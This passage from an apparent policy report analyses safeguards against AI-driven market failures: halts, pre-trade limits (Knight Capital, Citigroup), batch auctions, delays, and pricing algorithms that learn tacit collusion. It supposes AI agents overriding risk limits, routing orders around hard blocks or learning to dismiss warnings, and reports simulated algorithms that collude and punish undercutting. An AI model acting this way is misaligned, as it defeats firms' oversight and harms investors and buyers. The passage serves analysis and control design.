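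Either version would interfere with hedging. A bank that has sold options usually trades the underlying shares throughout the day to keep its risk small, and it would be exposed for as long as a stop lasted. Regulators could exempt orders that reduce a firm's risk, but this would let through much of the selling that the stop was supposed to prevent, because a fund that has borrowed to buy shares also reduces its risk when it sells them in a falling market.

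Linked markets would need to stop at the same time, or trading would move to whichever stayed open. By 2020, the stock and futures exchanges had more than 30 years of experience with halts, and one of them still relied on a phone call. A UK stop would also need cooperation from exchanges abroad, where the same agents might trade related contracts. Crypto exchanges would probably be the hardest to include.

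Restarting trading might be the hardest part. The buyers who returned in 2010 differed in their programs, owners and views about what shares were worth. Agents that share a model could all resume selling after 15 minutes. People would need a longer pause to change the agents' instructions or switch to another model, but a longer pause gives everyone more reason to sell before it starts. Some proposals for markets of AI agents therefore use tiered halts, which begin with milder restrictions.

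## Order limits and kill switches at trading firms

A trading halt stops a whole market after prices have moved. Most of trading firms' own controls act earlier, before an order reaches the exchange. These controls can catch a faulty program or a mistyped number, but they are much less useful when many firms' programs work as intended and all sell at once.

### From decision to exchange

A large order usually passes through several systems. A trader or a program decides what to buy or sell and enters it in an order management system. An execution algorithm splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders, and a router sends them to exchanges. Firms can place pre-trade controls at each stage:

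- A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the current market.
- A size limit blocks orders that are too large, in money or in number of shares.
- A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send.
- A repeat limit switches a strategy off after a set number of executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- An exposure limit caps the total amount that the firm has at risk, ideally including orders that have not yet traded.

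A price collar and a size limit would not stop a program that repeatedly sends orders for 100 shares at the market price, even a million times, because each order would pass both checks. The firm needs the other three controls to stop it.

Some controls are hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, while others are soft blocks, which show a warning the trader can dismiss. If these fail, the firm can use its kill switch to cancel all its untraded orders. A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades, so the firm still has to manage the resulting positions.

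### What the US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), mostly states what the controls must achieve and leaves their design to the broker.

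The EU's rules are more specific. MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, has a technical standard called RTS 6 for firms that use trading algorithms. The European Commission adopted the standard as *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), and the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU.

| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual orders | Reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, and apparent duplicates | Price collars, size limits, message limits and repeat limits |
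| Total exposure | Preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Limits based on the firm's capital, strategy and experience, among other things |
| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | The firm must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Testing | Regular review of whether the controls work | Tests before use, away from live trading, and yearly stress tests at twice the busiest levels of the past six months |
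| Annual review | Documented review, with certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment and a validation report, which senior management must approve |

RTS 6 allows a firm to override its controls and send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Systems that monitor trading must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

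Neither set of rules lets clients control their own financial limits. Under RTS 6, a client's orders must always pass through the broker's own pre-trade controls, and only the broker may change the limits. If the client used an AI agent, neither the agent nor its owner could raise them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its router sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the fault to 2003.

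In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router's program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace the old code on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

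From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then processed customers' orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled.

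Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

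A size limit would probably have caught nothing, because the average trade was for about 100 shares. Knight's price collar did not apply to these orders because customers had sent them before the market opened. The router did not compare the orders going in with the orders coming out. Such a check would have found a problem very quickly, since 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 each.

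The unexplained trades went into a Knight account with a $2 million exposure limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, and a hard block at $200 million would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. If losses also grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million with that block in place.

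This calculation adds purchases and short sales together. A limit on the difference between them would have been much weaker, because Knight's net position was only about $350 million at the end.

An exposure limit should work just as well for an AI agent, because it checks orders regardless of the reasons for them. The lesson about installing software is harder to apply. Knight could have compared the code on its eight servers, but a firm that rents a model from a supplier may not be able to inspect an update, or even know exactly when it happened.

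### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order for $444 billion.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice. The field the trader used to check the value depended on an outside price feed that was not working, so the program used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once and clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion.

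| What happened to the order | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks rejected part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept part of it, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part of it after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
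| Exchanges executed sales | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Hard blocks and automatic suspensions therefore stopped about 93% of the value. The execution algorithm also helped, because it was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Only about 0.3% of the original order sold. Yet within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Prices recovered after a few minutes, but Citigroup lost $48 million.

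Citigroup's orders probably caused the fall, given the timing, though the FCA says only that the two coincided. The FCA doesn't estimate how much other firms' automated selling added to the fall, so the episode doesn't give a measure of the feedback gain.

Citigroup's monitoring teams were little help. The team that normally watched the trader's desk was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, the covering team called other trading desks and checked news services to find out why. Another team, whose software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

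### Blocks, warnings and rehearsed stops

A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the London error. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion at the time. The London desk had only a soft block at $100 million. It added a $4 billion hard block eleven days after the error.

Firms use soft blocks because large orders are often legitimate, and blocking them all would lose business. But a single list of 711 warnings is barely more useful than no warning. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the safety of banks and large investment firms, reports that Citigroup's internal auditors had found in 2020 that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode such warnings.

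A hard block also needs a sensible threshold. The new $4 billion limit is about 70 times the trader's intended sale and nearly three times the amount sold on 2 May. A $4 billion error spread over a whole day would have reached the market much more slowly, so the limit helps, but it blocks only the largest errors. Citigroup also cut its hard block on individual share orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

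Traders should not set trading limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of automated quotes about 985 times, including 31 increases, without knowing that the firm's policy required approval. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price had moved 5%. In March 2020, Citigroup's electronic execution desk raised that threshold to 15% because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 accident. A temporary change could have an expiry date, so that keeping a looser limit requires a new decision.

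AI agents make this separation more important. An agent whose goal is to complete an order may treat a limit as an obstacle. If it has permission to change the limit, it might do so for what looks like a good reason. It might also find a route with weaker checks. At Citigroup, orders sent straight to an exchange were subject to a hard block based on the share's usual daily trading volume, while orders sent through the execution algorithm had only a soft block of this kind.

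Agents might handle soft warnings better than people do, since an agent could read all 711 warnings. But it could also learn that dismissing them gets orders done faster. Until firms have tested how agents respond to warnings, they would be safer relying on hard blocks.

Firms also need monitoring that does not depend on the control it is supposed to check. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off checks in its router that another system already performed. A software bug disabled several others at the same time, including one that detected duplicate orders. In May 2021 an algorithm began sending about 600 child orders a second for a single share. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert, because one of the disabled checks would have triggered it. An exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 2:45. It had sent more than a million by then, about 60%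 of them after the exchange noticed, based on the rate of 600 a second.

How quickly a firm stops a fault after noticing it depends partly on practice. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it traded. In 2022 Citigroup's trader noticed the wrong position at 9:07 and cancelled at 9:10:30, after several attempts. RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy for using the kill switch, to train staff in their emergency arrangements and to test those arrangements every year. A realistic test would probably include a failed price feed and a responsible team on leave.

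Stopping all trading can also create new risks. In May 2018 Citigroup tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not notice that the exchange had rejected the sale too. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A kill switch that stops one side of a hedge could cause a similar but larger loss, so firms need a plan for the positions that remain.

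Finding the right orders to cancel may be harder when an AI agent places them. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. A firm's records of this could be incomplete if an agent trades through several brokers or passes tasks to other agents. If the agent uses several brokers, a kill switch at one would not stop it from trading through the others.

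### When every firm stays within its limit

Suppose 50 firms trade the same group of shares, and each firm's limit lets it sell at most $40 million in ten minutes. Buyers will take up to $600 million in that time before prices fall sharply. In any ten-minute period, each firm has a 10% chance of selling its full $40 million, and otherwise it sells nothing. On average, five firms sell, for a total of $200 million.

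If the firms decide independently, their selling exceeds the $600 million that buyers will take only when at least 16 firms sell at once, which happens in about one period in 57,000. If all 50 firms use the same model and always make the same decision, they sell $2 billion in one period in ten, more than three times what buyers will take. Each firm sells equally often in both cases and stays within its limit, so a regulator who examined the firms one by one would find no difference between the two markets.

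Regulators could lower every limit to $12 million, so that 50 firms could never sell more than $600 million together. But a firm that needed to sell $40 million would have to wait more than half an hour, even when nobody else was selling. The limit would also become too loose again if another 50 firms joined the market.

The buyers' own limits can make matters worse. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their limits for changes in prices and liquidity. This is prudent for each firm, but in a crisis many firms may tighten their limits at the same time. If the buyers in this example halved theirs, they would buy only $300 million, and eight independent sellers would be enough to exceed that. Firms' automatic pauses had a similar effect in the flash crash.

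Limits on individual firms still help in such a crisis by reducing how much each can add to a fall. Without them, the 50 firms might have sold far more than $2 billion. But only a market-wide measure, such as a trading halt, can respond to the firms' combined selling. Testing has a similar gap. RTS 6 requires a firm to check that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading, but a firm cannot run its competitors' private algorithms alongside its own.

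Real firms fall between the two extremes in this example. The more they rely on the same AI models, the less protection separate limits give. The spending limits that some researchers propose for AI agents would have the same weakness if regulators set them one agent at a time.

### What reviews and enforcement cases can establish

Enforcement cases show where controls failed but not which accidents they prevented. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under its market access rule (SEC, 2013), but its case is little evidence of how well the rule worked at other brokers. The Citigroup case is more informative than most because the FCA recorded what each layer of controls stopped, though it covers only one order at one firm.

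Reviews of several firms are less biased towards disasters. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied them on internal servers so that an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review. The FCA also found out-of-date policies, limited testing at some firms, and controls with no clear owner. Some compliance staff did not understand the controls well enough to question them. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA said it had asked two firms for attestations, formal statements about meeting its requirements.

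The FCA's finding that all ten firms had adequate controls is encouraging but rather weak evidence, because the regulator relied mainly on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Before its accident, Knight's compliance department had also concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule. It had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification about five months before the accident. At Citigroup, internal auditors judged in November 2020 that key automated pre-trade checks in electronic execution were working effectively.

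Firms could test their controls better by sending deliberately faulty orders through a copy of the whole chain, from the trader's screen to a simulated exchange. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, which could not reveal gaps between them. Firms could also publish how many orders their controls block and how many of those were errors. Many blocked orders are probably legitimate, so the first number alone would exaggerate the benefit.

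The FCA's 2025 review found that some firms using algorithms from outside suppliers poorly understood how the suppliers had developed them, and that such firms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. The review made no separate findings about AI agents.

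## Batch auctions and deliberate delays

Batch auctions and deliberate delays change how quickly an exchange acts on orders, whereas order limits restrict what each firm can send. Economists proposed them mainly to end a costly race for speed, although some also expect them to make crashes less likely. The evidence for the first benefit is much better than for the second.

### A race for an outdated price

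Most stock exchanges trade continuously. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, and executes a trade as soon as two orders match. A trader who arrives a few microseconds (millionths of a second) ahead of the others can therefore take the whole profit from a price change everyone has seen.

Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, is offering 1,000 shares of an index fund at £10.00. The price of futures on the same index jumps, which makes the fund's shares worth £10.03. Six machines detect the jump at the same moment. The market maker's machine tries to cancel the old offer, and the five others try to buy at £10.00 before the cancellation goes through.

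| Microseconds after the jump | Message that reaches the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Buy order from trader A | Buys 1,000 shares at £10.00 |
| 46 | Buy order from trader B | Fails, because no shares are left |
| 48 | Market maker's cancellation | Fails, because it is too late |
| 50 to 60 | Buy orders from three more traders | Fail |

Trader A gains £30 at the market maker's expense. If all six machines are equally fast, the order of arrival is random and the market maker loses five races in six, or £25 per race on average. If it sells 10,000 shares to ordinary investors between races, it has to charge them an extra 0.25p per share to break even. Investors therefore pay for the race through a wider spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell.

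Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the design of the market causes the race for speed. Someone always profits from arriving first, even when all firms have the same information and technology. If one firm buys a faster connection, it wins every race until its rivals buy one too. After that, every firm has higher costs and the same chances as before. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

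### How much the races cost

For a long time nobody could measure these races well, because ordinary market data leave out orders and cancellations that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's records of every message, including the failed ones. They examined 2.2 billion messages about shares in the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

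The shares of each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

These small amounts add up to a cost of about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on trading outside the races. The average spread that traders actually paid was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. They also estimate that about £60 million a year is at stake in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

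The worldwide figure is a rough estimate that ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race, and it assumes that other markets resemble London in 2015. Budish also has a stake in the argument, since he helped propose batch auctions. But the method is transparent, and the finding that races are frequent and each worth little would hold even if the estimates changed a lot.

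### How a batch auction sets one price

A batch auction removes most of the reward for arriving first. Budish and his co-authors suggested holding one every tenth of a second, having used one second as their example in a 2013 version of the paper. Each auction has four steps:

1. The exchange collects orders and cancellations for the whole interval without showing them to other traders.
2. At the end, it adds up how many shares buyers want and how many sellers offer at each price.
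3. It finds the price at which the two totals meet and executes all the matching orders at that price.
4. It publishes the result and carries any unfilled orders into the next auction.

For example, buyers might want 20 shares at up to $10.00 and another 50 at up to $9.99, while sellers offer 50 at $10.00 or more and another 50 at $10.01 or more. In the auction, 20 shares trade at $10.00 and 30 remain for sale at that price.

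In the race for the index fund, all six messages would arrive within 60 microseconds of the jump. If the interval had more than 60 microseconds left when the jump happened, the market maker's cancellation would take effect before any trade. Even if the market maker failed to cancel, the five buyers would have to outbid one another for its 1,000 shares. This would push the price up from £10.00 towards £10.03, so the market maker would lose little.

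Speed still matters when news arrives just before an auction closes. According to *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order matching, if one trader is slower than another by d and the interval between auctions is L, the two reach the same auction with probability (L − d)/L. With a disadvantage of one millisecond and an interval of two milliseconds, the probability is one half. If chance decides between traders in the same auction, the slower one then wins a quarter of the time. With a disadvantage of 10 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, the faster trader has an advantage in only one race in 10,000.

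### How speed bumps differ

A speed bump adds a short delay but keeps continuous trading. The best-known example is at the US exchange IEX, which sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay also applies to cancellations, so in the race for the index fund, all six messages would have arrived 350 microseconds later and trader A would still have been first.

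The IEX delay protects a different kind of order, one whose price automatically follows prices on other exchanges. IEX receives those prices without the delay, so it can update these orders before a fast trader's message gets through the coil.

Other designs delay only the traders who want to take an existing offer. In the example, trader A's order would arrive after 391 microseconds, and the market maker's cancellation would arrive first, at 48. This protects ordinary offers too, but it favours market makers, who could display attractive prices and withdraw them whenever the market moved. The US exchange Cboe EDGA proposed such a delay in 2019, and the SEC rejected it.

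Exchanges that have added or removed speed bumps provide only modest evidence of their effects. NYSE American introduced a 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and removed it in 2019, which suggests the delay had not attracted enough trading to be worth keeping. Canada's TSX Alpha began delaying many orders by one to three milliseconds in 2015, but it changed its fees at the same time. Studies of Alpha conflict on whether trading costs rose across the Canadian market.

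### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best natural experiment comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had been the only large stock exchange that traded mainly through batch auctions. On 23 March 2020 it replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar South Korean stocks before and after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong instead and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

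| After the switch | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads | Up 5.1% on completed trades and 13.3% on displayed prices | Lower, estimated from short-term volatility |
| Depth (shares available) | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across the best five prices |
| Volatility | Up 5.4%, from each day's highest and lowest prices | Down about 18%, from price changes over two minutes |
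| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

The results on depth could both be true, because depth might fall at the best price and rise further away. On spreads, Indriawan and colleagues are more convincing. They estimated the spread in each auction from the prices of the orders left unfilled. Citadel Securities used two-minute volatility as a proxy for the spread, so its lower spreads and lower volatility are one finding. About two-thirds of the 18% drop in volatility it reports comes from a rise in Hong Kong, not a fall in Taiwan. Citadel Securities is also a market maker, with a commercial interest in how exchanges trade.

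The South Korean comparison also fits the theory of racing. Market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36%. Their other costs and profits fell by 11%, perhaps because they could adjust their holdings at any time instead of every five seconds. On net, trading costs rose mainly in heavily traded stocks and did not change significantly in the least traded third.

Neither study fully isolates the effect of the change in trading rules. The switch came during the pandemic sell-off, although Indriawan and colleagues left out February to April in their main comparison and found similar results when they included those months. The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018) announced that new order types and modified rules on extreme price moves would take effect the same day. Taiwan's futures exchange also planned to start a real-time data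 feed that day, according to Hedgeweek, and faster data could have encouraged racing.

Taiwan also held its auctions much less often than every tenth of a second, the interval that Budish and his co-authors recommend. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall as the exchange shortened the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014. Together with the South Korean comparison, this suggests that the best interval may be between zero and 25 seconds, but no exchange of this size has tested a tenth of a second.

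### Whether slower trading prevents crashes

Reducing wasteful races and preventing crashes are separate aims. A market with no races could still crash because everyone wanted to sell. The studies of the London data and the Taiwanese switch are mainly relevant to reducing races, and neither examined how a market behaves in a crash.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that market makers would offer more shares if batch auctions removed their fear of losing speed races, and that a deeper market would be less vulnerable to small flash crashes. This is plausible, but the letter doesn't test it.

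*On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) provides the most direct evidence. It uses the actual orders for one large Indian stock from April to June 2006, a period with two rapid crashes, to calculate what would have happened if the exchange had matched them in auctions. With one auction a second, prices would have moved almost exactly as they did in continuous trading. With one a minute, the crashes would have been milder. On 22 May, the day's highest price was about 30% above its lowest, and one-minute auctions would have reduced that gap to about 14%. On 19 May, they would have reduced it from about 17% to 13%.

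Jagannathan also gives an example of why waiting can help. Suppose one seller offers 100 shares at 100 or more and another offers 500 at 200 or more, while one buyer wants 100 shares at up to 100 and another wants 500 at up to 200. In an auction, 500 shares trade at 200 and the lower bid is left unfilled. In continuous trading, the result depends on the order of arrival. In 16 of the 24 possible sequences, all four orders are filled, so no bids remain. If a panicked seller who will accept any price then arrives, along with a bargain-hunter who bids 1, the price falls to 1. After the auction, the same seller would have received 100 from the buyer whose bid was still unfilled.

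This evidence covers only one stock and two crashes, and it assumes traders would have sent the same orders at the same times under different rules. Jagannathan expects many would not, especially short-term traders who try to end the day holding no shares. One-minute auctions softened the temporary part of the crashes but barely changed the stock's total fall on either day. Small traders did worse, losing about two-thirds more on 19 May.

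The length of the interval matters partly because new buyers need time to arrive. A delay makes each round of reaction last longer but does not by itself lower the feedback gain. At a gain of 0.9, a cascade needs 21 rounds to run most of its course. IEX's delay would add only about seven milliseconds over those rounds, too little for that, while one-minute auctions would stretch them over 21 minutes. Orders from buyers who arrived in that time would offset some of the sales and lower the gain, but if nobody wanted to buy, the price would fall just as far, only more slowly.

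Auctions might also have weakened the link between trading volume and the fund company's selling program in the 2010 flash crash. Jagannathan calculated that one-minute auctions would reduce volume by about 20%, because more of the original buyers and sellers would trade directly with each other. A similar reduction in 2010 would have slowed the program's sales. But auctions every tenth of a second would still have allowed 150 rounds of trading during the worst 15 seconds.

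### Objections to batch auctions and delays

**Traders can move to a faster exchange.** Brolley and Cimon model this problem and find that a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on the faster one, according to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026). The delay may make the slower exchange safer for market makers and the faster one more dangerous. Regulators could avoid this by applying the same rule to every exchange, but they would first need much more confidence in the rule. Exchanges have little reason to slow trading voluntarily, since they earn fees on trading volume and volume rose when Taiwan abandoned auctions. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, although some have tested related ideas.

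**Prices may reflect news more slowly.** Between auctions, traders cannot see the current orders or know whether their own will trade. Citadel Securities argues that this makes it harder to correct differences between related prices. But a tenth of a second is a short wait for an investor, and in Taiwan only one of the four main measures of price efficiency improved under continuous trading. The objection is stronger for one-minute auctions, the kind that some evidence links to milder crashes.

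**Market makers may not offer better prices.** *Discrete or continuous trading?* (Haas and Zoican, 2016) shows that an auction can close before market makers have processed new information, which leaves their offers outdated again. The model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) shows that very frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader arrives in time, faces no competing bids and keeps the profit. A longer interval brings in more competitors but makes everyone wait longer, so an exchange would have to find the right length by experiment.

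**Many orders may arrive just before an auction closes**, because traders want to use the latest news. The burst of messages could overload the exchange and bring back the race for speed. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) studies auctions that close at an unpredictable time, so a trader who waits too long risks missing one. Random closing times may spread orders out within the interval, but they do not stop agents that share a model from all selling in the same auction.

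### Mandatory delays for AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, considers a mandatory delay between an AI agent's decision and its action in a market. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the delay is an option for regulators to examine.

A delay of this kind, unlike a speed bump, is meant to give a person or an automated system time to notice a bad decision and stop it. How long the delay should be depends on which of them is responding.

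People need minutes to respond to an error. Citigroup's trader took three and a half minutes to cancel the mistaken order of 2022, and one monitoring team took more than 20 minutes to react. Automatic checks are much faster. A program can compare an order with a limit in well under a millisecond, and a one-second delay would probably be enough to check whether many agents were selling the same share. An AI model that had to read and reason to make the check might need several seconds or more.

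Longer delays cost more because the price can move while an order waits. Suppose a share typically moves by 2% over a trading day of six and a half hours. If successive price changes are independent, the typical move grows with the square root of time.

| Delay | Typical price move during the delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 second | 0.004% |
| 1 second | 0.013% |
| 3.5 minutes | 0.19% |
| 20 minutes | 0.45% |

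The average spread in the London data was about 0.03%. A one-second delay would expose a trader to a typical move of less than half that amount, while a delay long enough for a prepared person would expose the trader to about six times as much. In a crash, prices move much faster, so either delay would expose the trader to a larger move.

A person also could not review every order. An agent that makes one decision a second would have 210 orders waiting after three and a half minutes. Overloaded human oversight is one of the failures Reid and colleagues examine. It would probably be better to delay all of an agent's orders by about a second for automatic checks, and to hold them for several minutes only when a check raises an alarm. A person would then decide whether to stop the agent rather than judge each order.

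Delays should not apply to cancellations. If they did, an agent acting as a market maker could not withdraw an outdated offer before faster traders took it, as in the race for the index fund. Even with this exemption, a delay could do harm in a crash if it held back buyers. Exempting buyers too would help when prices fell, but it would also let agents with a shared error push prices up.

A firm can delay its own agents, but it will lose trades to competitors that don't. An exchange can apply the same delay to all its members if they label their agents' orders honestly. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, where agents meet on public networks with no central authority, nobody can impose a delay.

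## Rules against pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Pricing algorithms are programs that set the prices of goods such as petrol or hotel rooms. They can do harm that lasts for years without any crash, whereas batch auctions and delays target harm that develops within seconds or minutes. Sellers normally keep one another's prices down because each can win customers by undercutting the rest. If their algorithms learn to stop undercutting, buyers pay more.

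Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without having made an agreement. Competition law mostly targets agreements, and it tolerates tacit collusion partly because it is hard for people to achieve. That tolerance makes less sense if algorithms can do it easily.

### How two algorithms learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a Q-learning algorithm. Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring higher rewards.

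In each period, both algorithms chose one of 15 prices. These ranged from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit. Each algorithm remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each possible price, it kept an estimate of long-run profit, which it updated after trying that price:

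new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithms first chose prices at random, then gradually switched to the prices with the highest estimates. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the algorithms' profits on a scale from 0%, the profit under competition, to 100%, the profit under monopoly pricing. The algorithms reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the case the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85%. If each seller earned 6 under competition and 10 under monopoly pricing, 85% would mean a profit of 9.4.

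High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the algorithms might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, it dropped to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms without memory, which could not punish, earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

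| Market | Profit gain (0% = competition, 100% = monopoly) |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two sellers with a weight on future profit of 0.35 | 16% |

The last figure is close to the competitive level, since rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would alone produce a gain of almost 12%.

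The main objection is that the algorithms learned very slowly. A typical session took about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Firms could train algorithms in simulations first, but what the algorithms learn transfers poorly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, so prior training helped somewhat. The researchers also mention that collusion may be easier between algorithms of the same type, and they did not test very different ones against each other.

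### When undercutting pays

A simple model shows what a rule would have to change. Suppose two sellers both charge a high price, and each expects that if it undercuts the other, they will compete for ever afterwards. Let πC be a seller's profit per period from colluding, πD its profit in the period when it undercuts, and πN its profit from competing. Colluding for ever is worth πC / (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth πD + δπN / (1 − δ). Collusion is therefore at least as profitable when

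δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN).

If a seller earns 10 from colluding, 15 from undercutting and 6 from competing, the threshold is 5/9, or 0.56. A seller with δ = 0.7 would collude, because colluding is worth 33 in total and undercutting is worth 29. If a rule raised the profit from undercutting to 25, the threshold would rise to 15/19, or 0.79. The same seller would then cut its price, because undercutting would be worth 39.

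Calvano's algorithms punished only temporarily. If we assume six periods of competition followed by a return to high prices, instead of permanent punishment, the two thresholds become 0.56 and 0.87, so the rule has a somewhat larger effect.

Real sellers may be far more patient than this. A seller that changes prices daily and values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today has a δ of about 0.9997. Undercutting for one day would tempt this seller only if it earned more than a thousand times the daily profit from colluding. A brief reward for price cuts would not change the behaviour of a perfectly rational seller this patient, but it might affect algorithms that learn by trial and error. In the simulations, profits fell gradually as δ fell, starting well before δ reached the theoretical threshold of about 0.4 for that market.

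### German petrol stations

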